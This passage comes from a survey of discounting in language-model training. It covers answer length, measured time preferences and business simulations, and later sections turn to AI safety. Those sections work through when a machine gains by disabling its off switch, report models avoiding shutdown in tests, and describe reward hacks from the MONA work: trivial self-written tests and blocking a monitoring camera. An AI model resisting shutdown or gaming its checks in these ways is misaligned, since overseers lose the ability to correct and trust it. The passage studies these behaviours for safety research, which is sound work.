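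| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
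| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The large gains on AMC 2023 are less reliable because that contest has only a few dozen problems. Some discounted runs also had more attempts per problem to make up for their shorter answers, and the extra attempts could have improved accuracy.

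Among the discounted models that matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy, the team reported the one with the shortest answers. The table therefore shows that a suitable γ existed in each case, but not that every value near 1 would have worked. In a separate test with a smaller model, lowering γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy.

Discounting is one way to limit the length of answers. Yang and colleagues list others, such as giving no reward to answers above a fixed limit, or subtracting a penalty that grows with the overrun. Under discounting, a wrong answer earns zero at any length, so a model gains nothing by failing sooner, whereas a penalty for every token can give a short wrong answer a higher score than a long one.

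### Guessing a number in fewer turns

Liu and colleagues tested discounting on a game in which fewer turns indicate better play. An agent guesses a hidden number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. Liu and colleagues put the best turn count at log₂ 50, or about 5.6, but an exact count gives at most six guesses and an average of 4.9.

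When a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained with several values of γ, lower values reduced the number of turns towards the optimum. In one game after training with γ = 0.9, the agent guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, leaving 22 as the only possible number. In one game after training with γ = 0.999, it used all ten of its guesses and repeated at least one.

With γ = 0.9, a correct guess in turn 5 is worth 0.66 and one in turn 10 only 0.39. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.996 and 0.991, so the agent gains almost nothing by guessing correctly sooner. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to this missing incentive, but an agent that runs out of guesses misses the reward at any γ. The lower γ may therefore also have made the strategy easier to learn.

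An experiment with even shorter episodes gave a less clear result. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code in at most three turns. Average accuracy on two tests was 45.4% for γ = 0.5, 45.1% for 0.7, 46.9% for 0.9 and 46.2% for 1.

Ding and colleagues conclude that a discount factor of γ = 0.9 is best. However, their figures for γ = 1 are identical to those they report for a version without partial credit for wrong answers, while the γ = 0.9 version included that credit. When they added only discounting to the version without partial credit, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 45.3%. With three turns, γ = 0.9 multiplies the final reward by 0.81 for the first turn, so a large effect is unlikely either way.

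### Tasks that need many turns

Discounting did much more harm in longer tasks. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps for up to 50 turns. In one of their examples, the agent must move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off the two other alarms. A program checks each of these three requirements, and an attempt succeeds only if all of them hold at the end.

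Their method runs these checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any progress. Two scores then determine how training changes the model. The first compares whole attempts by their undiscounted rewards. The second credits each turn with the rewards from that turn onwards, and only this score uses γ. The following table gives the share of 168 test tasks that the agents completed, averaged over three training runs:

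| Model size | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.5% | 3 points |
| 9 billion parameters | 68.2% | 78.2% | 10 points |
| 35 billion parameters | 65.1% | 78.7% | 13.5 points |

The gain for the smallest model is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the gains for the other two are clearer. Removing the discount from a different training method, GiGPO, made no difference at 4 billion parameters but raised completion from 57% to 74% at 35 billion.

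Ma and colleagues call the cause a *length tax*. Each extra turn discounts all later rewards, as seen from earlier turns, by a further fraction 1 - γ, or 5% at γ = 0.95, whether the turn was idle or gathered information the agent needed. In more than 90% of the groups where every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1 reduced this share to between 5% and 16%.

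The agents duly learned to finish sooner. Compared with ordinary GRPO, discounting made attempts 9% shorter at 4 billion parameters and 20% shorter at 9 billion. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the effect varied with the difficulty of the task:

| Difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
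| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

On the hard tasks, the discounted agent seems to have lost more success than its discounted objective justified. With γ = 0.95, halving the success rate is worthwhile only if it saves more than 13 turns, and this agent saved about seven. The comparison is rough because the turn counts are averaged over successful and failed attempts.

Ma and colleagues found similar evidence in another test, where they discounted only the groups in which every attempt had succeeded, so that γ mainly broke ties between successes. Completion still fell by more than four points in the two larger models. Perhaps a single network that learns to finish early on easy tasks then does the same on hard ones. The theorem about accuracy and length doesn't rule this out, because it describes the best available policy, not what a network learns before reaching it.

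### When discounting saves effort and when it removes work

The experiments' results are compatible because discounting removed different kinds of steps. The mathematics models could drop many reasoning tokens and still reach the same answers, and the number-guessing agent could replace poor guesses with better ones. In AppWorld, the agent needed many turns for tasks such as looking up information or changing a setting.

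Ayoub and colleagues adjusted γ until accuracy began to fall, whereas Ma and colleagues compared only 0.95 and 1. An agent that solves the guessing game in five turns with γ = 0.9 keeps 66% of the reward, but one that completes a 31-turn task with γ = 0.95 keeps only 21%. Milder discounting, such as γ = 0.995, would have kept 86% and might have saved some turns in AppWorld without causing as many tasks to fail.

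A designer can estimate in advance whether a given γ leaves room for preparation. If n extra turns raise the chance of success from p to q, they are worthwhile when

γⁿq > p.

Suppose a language-model agent runs the tool-repair machine and receives a single reward of 1 for completing an order. With a worn tool it succeeds 70% of the time. Repairing the tool by ordering and fitting a part raises this to 95% but takes ten extra turns. With γ = 0.95, the expected discounted reward is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 with the repair and 0.70 without it, so training favours an agent that skips the repair. This would be true even if the repair guaranteed success. The repair gives the higher expected discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.970.

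Discounting is reasonable when extra steps are mostly waste and the designer can check that accuracy does not fall, preferably measuring the hardest tasks separately because an average can hide a drop there. If a task needs long preparation, γ = 1 with a limit on turns is safer, provided the limit allows enough turns to prepare. A designer who wants to save money or time can penalize their use directly, because a per-turn discount treats a quick, cheap query the same as a slow, expensive experiment.

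Discounting has a different use when every turn has its own reward. In *Kevin* (2025), a model writes a small program for a graphics processor and revises it over several turns. Each version gets a score for correctness and speed. The last version may be worse than an earlier one, so rewarding only the final result could penalise a good attempt. Each turn instead gets credit equal to the discounted sum, or discounted maximum, of its own score and later ones.

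Suppose three versions score 0, 0 and 1. If γ = 0.5, the turns that produced them receive credit of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If γ = 0, the first two turns receive none, although the third may have built on them. If γ = 1, all three receive full credit, even if one of them contributed nothing. Here γ is the designer's guess at how much an early draft helped a later one, and it need not reflect any preference about delay.

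### After the episode ends

Setting γ = 1 gives equal weight to every reward within an episode and no weight to anything afterwards. Suppose a developer trains the tool-repair machine without discounting, in four-step episodes that each start with a worn tool. Repairing the tool earns -3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 3, while continuing to work with it worn earns 4, so the machine learns never to repair. If its owner then runs it for a year, it will keep working with a worn tool, although regular repairs would earn more over that time.

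To change this, the developer has to make training count reward from beyond a single episode. If two episodes share one tool and the machine learns from their combined reward, repairing the tool at the start earns 11 over eight steps, compared with 8 for continuing to work. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies the same principle to information. An agent that will face the same environment twice can spend the first episode learning where things are, then reach its goal quickly in the second. Training across episodes can teach this strategy because the second episode's reward reinforces exploration in the first.

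A developer can also include the later gain in the final reward. A bonus of more than 1 for leaving the tool in good condition would make repair worthwhile even in a single four-step episode. An agent trained with γ = 1 may therefore act for the benefit of later episodes or ignore them, depending on what its rewards covered. Language models also learn from large amounts of human text before this training, so the preferences they express about next year need not match any γ a developer chose.

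## Time preferences measured in language models

Researchers measure a language model's time preference with a method they have long used on people. They ask the model to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, vary the larger sum, and look for the amount at which the model's choice changes.

Suppose a model takes $100 now rather than $104 in a year, but would wait a year for $106. It is about indifferent at $105, so its discount factor for a year is 100/105, or 0.952. Economists usually convert this into a yearly interest rate. For a later sum X and a delay of T years, the rate is

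r = ln(X/100)/T,

which is 4.9% in this case.

The calculation assumes that each answer reflects the model's own time preference. But the model's training text describes many such experiments, so it may give the answer that a typical person would. Or it may be giving advice. Someone who can borrow at 5% should choose $106 in a year over $100 now, however impatient she is, because she can borrow $100 today and repay $105 out of the later payment. For every client who can borrow at that rate, a good adviser would switch from recommending $100 now to recommending the later payment once it exceeds $105. The fitted discount rate would then be the bank's 5% interest rate, whatever the time preference of the adviser or the client.

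### Choosing for a user

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between 2024 and 2025. Their prompt began "You're making a choice for a user" and offered $100 now or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The larger sum rose in small steps, from $100.10 to $105 for a one-month delay and from $111 to $250 for a five-year delay. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the repetitions.

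A chooser with a single interest rate would take the $100 unless the later sum exceeded a certain amount. Fish and colleagues looked for the rate that best fit a model's choices. The *reliability score* is 1 minus the average distance between the choices that rate predicts and the model's actual choices. A model that tossed a coin every time would score 0.5, and one that followed a single rate exactly would score 1.

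| Model | Fitted yearly rate | One month only | Five years only | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 5.6% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.98 |

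The rates for the 16 models ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models were generally more reliable but not always more patient. Anthropic's Sonnet models became more patient between versions 3.5 and 4.5, while the rate for Google's Pro models fell and then doubled. A company that upgrades to a newer model could therefore unintentionally change how much its software discounts the future.

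The company can prevent this by stating the rate it wants. When the prompt gave the user's interest rate, the 15 models that took this test chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time, even though the options were nearly equal in value at that rate.

Nine of the 16 models had their highest rate at one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may be allowing for a switching cost, such as the trouble of keeping track of a payment. They also mention hyperbolic discounting as another explanation. The results for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which wanted $2.09 extra to wait a month, allow a rough comparison of the two:

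| | One month | Six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted rate | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| 9% a year plus $1.34 for any wait | 24.8% | 11.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% |
| Hyperbolic, matched at one month | 24.8% | 23.6% | 22.4% | 16.2% |

A fixed charge fits much better than a hyperbola. A single percentage cut to any delayed payment would fit about as well as the fixed charge, and would be a kind of present bias.

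In one trial, this model chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the user might need the cash, the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and the extra $5 was hardly worth the trouble. The possible default is a forecast and the trouble is extra effort, so neither is a preference for having the same benefit sooner.

### Whose preference the answers express

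If a model answers on someone's behalf, its choices should change with the person. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to name the first choice in the list where it would wait for the later sum.

The team then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The two instructions could move the average discount factor by at most 0.33, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini came close to that limit. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, while the answers of GPT-4o and a small Llama model varied almost at random.

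DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini also chose more patiently in the role of a finance minister and less patiently in an imagined disaster. No model's choices changed with whether the person lived in Iran, the USA or Europe. When told to act as an AI, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini both made future-oriented choices, and Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that the two models have internalised this orientation. But both models also changed their answers to suit other roles, so these choices may only reflect an idea of how an AI would choose.

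The list was also too coarse to distinguish high levels of patience. The highest discount factor it could record was 0.95, the ratio of 19 cents to 20. All the models that Fish and colleagues tested would wait a month for about 2% more money or less, so they would have reached this ceiling.

### Choices that fit no discount rate

A fitting procedure returns a rate even when a model's choices follow no sensible pattern. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, checked for this in open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They varied the delay and the *premium*, which is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one, and fitted the chance of waiting as

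P(wait) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. An agent that discounts should have a negative b₁ and a positive b₂, so that a longer delay requires a larger premium.

Most of the models did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B's required compensation fell as the delay grew, which no discount factor between 0 and 1 can produce. The larger Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but its implied discounting changed when it reasoned before answering.

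These results are a reason for caution about a finding in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people on a 27-question test designed for humans. The human value of k, which measures how steeply a hyperbolic discounter discounts, was about 0.013 per day. At that value, $100 in a month is worth $72 today. With k three to eight times lower, it is worth $88 to $95.

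Those models would still require $5 to $13 extra to wait a month for $100, compared with $0.26 to $2.09 for the models that Fish and colleagues tested. The models, sums and questions all differed, so the gap has no single explanation. A rate measured with one questionnaire may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

### Payments that arrive too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. In 960 investment prompts, a model could choose $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts gave a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller payment could meet.

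Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters, chose the payment that would arrive too late in 47% to 53% of these cases. The size of the larger sum made almost no difference, so the near-even split does not mean that the model valued the two sums about equally. Its answer depended on which option was listed first. Without a deadline, the same model had a stable preference regardless of order, so a test that measured only patience would have missed the problem.

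Choosing correctly in this comparison requires only recognizing that money due in ten years cannot arrive within five, so it does not require patience. Of the 30 models compared, only frontier models such as the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple either-or rule that failed at longer deadlines.

### Changing the preference inside a model

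The same team used four methods to look for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that determine its choice. In one, they copied internal activity from a run that led to one choice into a run that led to the other, and checked whether the choice changed. The model processes text through 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. All four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, with an especially strong effect at layer 24.

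They then constructed a *steering vector*, a pattern of activity associated with long-term choices, and added it to the model's activity as it answered. Adding it at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 77%. Subtracting the vector made short-term answers more likely. In open-ended writing, adding the vector shifted the model's focus from urgent problems towards strategy.

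A simple classifier could read the time preference most accurately at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. Increasing the steering strength from 50 to 60 reduced the quality of the text. The layers also carry other information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far.

Steering doesn't give a model a forecast it lacks. In the prompts with a deadline, the short-term payment was the right choice, so a stronger preference for long-term answers would not have helped the model notice the date. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave tests of agents that act over many turns to future work, so it is not known whether the steered model would spend more on a real investment.

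### Spending early to earn later

The stated rates suggest that language models should invest readily. Suppose a model with a rate of 5% a year runs the tool-repair machine, and each step lasts a day. The ten instalments from a repair are worth 9.99 today, and the repair costs 4. Impatience would prevent the repair only if the model's rate were above about 7,000% a year. If the model doesn't make the repair, it is more likely that it expects too few good steps, or that it planned the repair and never carried it out, than that it is impatient.

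Business simulations test how models weigh present against future rewards over hundreds of decisions. Most score an agent on the money it has at the end, so an agent that follows its instructions has no reason to discount earnings within the run. The risk of bankruptcy gives it a reason to be careful, however.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these simulations, gave each of 15 models $80,000 to run a shop that buys from suppliers and sells abroad. The shop pays fixed costs every day, so its cash shrinks if left idle, but unsold stock incurs storage fees and fetches only a reduced price at the end. Each model ran the shop ten times, and 51% of all runs lost money. Average final wealth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert-written strategy that used only information available to the models reached $436,195.

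*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models a simulated software company with $1 million and no customers, to run for 500 days. Advertising and research cost money immediately and bring in revenue weeks later. Only three models ended their best run with more than $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Each of the three went bankrupt in at least one of its three runs. A simple set of fixed rules made $15.8 million, though its designers had first tuned its settings in the simulator.

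Two other simulations gave similar results. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a startup for a simulated year, and five made a profit on average. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had 11 models manage a company's finances for up to 132 months, and only 16% of runs lasted to the end. Larger models did not do reliably better.

Stated patience is a poor guide to how models behave in these simulations. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest one-month discount rate in the tests by Fish and colleagues, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the most active investor in the shop simulation. It reinvested its sales revenue, which let it spend 199% of its starting capital over the run. In the startup simulation by He and colleagues, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt in two of three runs.

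### Impatience, poor forecasts or a lost plan

Most of the failures that these researchers explain come from poor forecasts, or from plans that the agents made and did not follow.

The best evidence about forecasts comes from scripted sellers that Pan and colleagues ran in their simulated market, changing only how the sellers chose products. A seller that used the available evidence about demand ended with $63,600 more than one that bought only the cheapest products. A seller that bought in bulk without looking at demand did worst. It finished $14,600 behind the one that bought the cheapest products, and more willingness to invest would not have helped it.

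Each week, Chen and colleagues asked their agents to predict how much cash they would have four weeks later. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. The latter three went bankrupt within 160 days in every run. This comparison covers only five models, and the stronger ones may simply have been better at everything.

In a simulation by He and colleagues, several agents identified what to do but didn't do it. Each agent could see only the last 20 turns and could keep earlier information only by writing it in a notebook. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether it could finish a job on time and a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four jobs without checking any of them. Grok 4.20 noted that it had one month of money left and carried on as before.

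The three most successful models used the notebook much more than most others, and Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. But notes alone were not enough, since Sonnet 4.6 wrote more often than the second-placed GLM-5 and still lost money. Letting agents see more of their history also helped only up to a point. Of four models tested, three did best with 30 turns in view and one with 20, and all four did worse with more.

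Some agents behaved as an impatient agent would. In the shop simulation, Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22% of its capital. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly decided to cut spending, wait and protect its cash, and its best run ended with about $71,000. But an agent that expects its investments to fail, or is avoiding the risk of bankruptcy, would act the same way.

Other agents had the opposite problem and tied up too much money in inventory. MiniMax M3 bought stock that sold slowly, and GPT-5.5 had run out of cash by day 19 of one run because it put about $90,000 into inventory. GPT-5.5 recovered by selling off slow-moving products and rewriting its pricing program. An impatient agent would be unlikely to spend so much on unsold goods.

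Chen and colleagues also shortened their simulation to 50 days, and every model they tested still finished with less than it started with. They conclude that the models have trouble coordinating decisions even over a short period. But 50 days leaves little time to recover the cost of finding customers, and they do not report whether any strategy could make a profit that quickly.

A more direct test would be to tell the agent exactly what an investment will return. If it then invests, it previously lacked a forecast. If it writes down a plan to invest and doesn't carry it out, it has lost track of the plan. Impatience becomes a plausible explanation only if the agent knows the return, remembers it, faces no serious risk and still refuses. Pan and colleagues' software can restart a business from any saved point, so researchers could run all these comparisons from the same position.

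## Long horizons, power-seeking and short-horizon training

An agent that will give up reward now for more reward later has a reason to repair its tool. It may also have a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, because it receives no reward once it is off.

Suppose the tool-repair machine earns 1 per step and expects a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off for good after this step. It can spend the step disabling the off switch instead of working. This costs it 1 now and raises its expected reward by 0.2 in every later step, so the machine gains if

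0.2γ + 0.2γ² + 0.2γ³ + … > 1.

The sum equals 0.2γ/(1 - γ), and the condition holds when γ is above 1/1.2, or about 0.833. More generally, if preventing shutdown costs c and brings b per step afterwards, it pays when

γ > c/(c + b).

The threshold for repair was 0.824, so a designer would have little room to choose a γ at which the machine repairs its tool but leaves the switch alone. If the chance of shutdown rose to 25%, the shutdown threshold would fall to 0.8, and every machine with a γ high enough to repair its tool would also disable the switch. The calculation uses only the sizes and dates of the rewards, and by that measure both actions are worthwhile.

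Both actions also depend on a forecast. A machine that doesn't know what the switch does has no reason to touch it.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

The machine disables its switch because of its particular rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what agents would do under most of the rewards they might have. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. A reward function gives every state s a reward R(s). If V*(s) is the best return from s under that function, then

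power(s) = (1 - γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) - R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front converts the remaining return to a reward per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward of a single state, 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there will choose the better of the two. The larger of the two rewards averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 0.9.

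Turner and colleagues then prove that optimal policies tend to keep options open, meaning that for any reward function, they do so under most of the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose an agent must end up switched off, in workshop A or in workshop B, and these states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, an agent that cares about the long run avoids shutdown.

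The result is broadest for agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. For these agents, it covers many environments in which shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. For lower γ, the proof requires a stricter match between the options that follow each action. Turner and colleagues also show that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that gains power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. But they only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

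A greedy agent, with γ = 0, has no general tendency to avoid shutdown, because it gives no weight to the options it would have later. Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms, and it can stay in any room. If all rewards are drawn at random from the same distribution, a greedy agent compares only the off state with the corridor, so it avoids shutdown only when the corridor has the higher immediate reward, which happens half the time. An agent with γ near 1 compares the off state with the best of the nine rooms, so it prefers shutdown only one time in ten.

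### From optimal policies to trained agents

These theorems describe optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Trained agents are rarely optimal, and designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points but add that designers may struggle to specify a reward function without bad incentives. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to many non-optimal decision procedures. This partly addresses the first point, but the results still concern how many possible goals lead to power-seeking, not which goals training produces.

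Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much from the counting. He points out that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. In that case, designers could make something close to shutdown attractive just by adding states. If a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, we also can't infer much about ordinary shutdown from the number of states.

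Thorstad adds that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it by every available means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the argument to trained agents. They assumed that, after training, all reward functions that fit the training data are equally likely. If one such function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two of its rewards gives an equally likely function that favours staying on, as long as γ is high enough. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption because trained models generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

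He also argues that a request to shut down is evidence about later rewards. Suppose the owner wants to stop the tool-repair machine because it is spoiling the goods, and the machine's reward includes that damage. The request should then lower the machine's forecast of later rewards, perhaps below zero, and a patient machine would have more reason to stop than an impatient one. This reply works only if the reward reflects what the owner cares about, and the worry about shutdown arises mainly when it doesn't.

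Some trained models resist shutdown in tests. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The experiment does not show that a long horizon causes resistance, because the models were in the middle of a task they had been told to finish and the researchers did not vary how far ahead the models had learned to look.

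### A proposal to ban some long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that long-term planning agents have a theoretical incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to reveal this. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

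*Position* (2025) argues that regulators should decide which agents to regulate based on the sequences of actions the agents take on their own, rather than the computing power behind them. Meanwhile, research on agents has moved towards longer tasks, such as the app tasks and simulated businesses described earlier.

Any such rule needs a workable definition of long-term planning. The discount factor used in training can't provide one, because it doesn't determine how far ahead an agent acts, as the earlier examples of shaped rewards and four-step episodes showed. Counting autonomous actions is easier, but it doesn't measure planning, since a thermostat can act alone for years without planning. A regulator would probably have to test what an agent gives up now for later gains, but Cohen and colleagues expect the most dangerous agents to pass such tests.

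### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

A developer might avoid the problem by training agents to optimise only the present step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a way to do this without losing all the benefits of planning.

They target *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. A chatbot that flatters its users can do this in a single step. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that work only in combination, such as disabling a monitor and then exploiting its absence. Developers usually change the reward after they notice a hack, which fails if the hack is too subtle to notice.

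An agent trained with MONA maximises

immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The overseer bases approval on how much they estimate the action will help later, without seeing what happens. Rewards from later steps don't count, so γ = 0. Like the shaped rewards described earlier, the approval can make a myopic agent act for the future, but the foresight comes from the overseer's judgement.

Suppose the tool-repair machine's overseer expects ten good steps from a repair and values them at 5.86. She gives 5.86 in approval for repairing a worn tool and none for disabling the off switch. The machine then scores working at 1, repairing at -3 + 5.86 = 2.86 and disabling the switch at 0, so it repairs the tool. Because the overseer knows which action she wants, she can encourage repairing without also encouraging disabling the switch, which was not possible using γ.

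Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has an incentive to influence only its present state, reward and approval. It therefore gains nothing by setting up a hack for later, but it could still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking now.

### Trivial tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote a program. Another language model scored the test cases for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of these tests it passed.

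Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the program's score also reinforced how the model had written the tests. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough hidden tests. Under MONA, the program's score reinforced only the program, and the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on the hidden tests.

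Both methods used the same scores, and MONA prevented the trick without anyone having to notice it. The result held up over ten training runs with each method. The setup was artificial in that the researchers told the model to be a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. They think this instruction affected what the model tried during learning.

The other experiment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one box. But if it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can deliver two. The reward for a second box offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50. So an agent that optimizes reward over the whole episode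 gains by blocking the camera whenever it has time to deliver both boxes.

Farquhar and colleagues took the approval from the values of a policy that behaves as intended. They added noise to imitate a less reliable overseer and varied how many steps the agent optimised. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step delivered a single box, as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisy approval, the results went through three stages as the horizon grew:

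- at short horizons, the agent failed to deliver a box;
- at intermediate horizons, it delivered one box;
- at long horizons, it blocked the camera and delivered two.

Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good results without hacking. The researchers could find it because they knew what the hack looked like. A developer facing a hack that nobody can recognise would see only that longer horizons bring more reward, and might choose one that is too long.

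### When the overseer is a learned model

In the camera experiment, approval came from a policy known to be good, which a real developer would not have. Heath (2026) replaced this policy with a learned overseer in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. One classifier predicted how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, and another predicted how likely it was to be part of a hack. The agent's reward was the difference between the two probabilities.

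| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team released, so they are not an independent replication. The last row comes from a pilot run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath ran most settings only once.

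The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that seldom delivers one box has little chance to learn the harder task of blocking the camera and delivering two. Heath notes that longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or the hacking. The pilot does show that the original result depended heavily on the ideal approval.

### What short-sighted training gives up and what it misses

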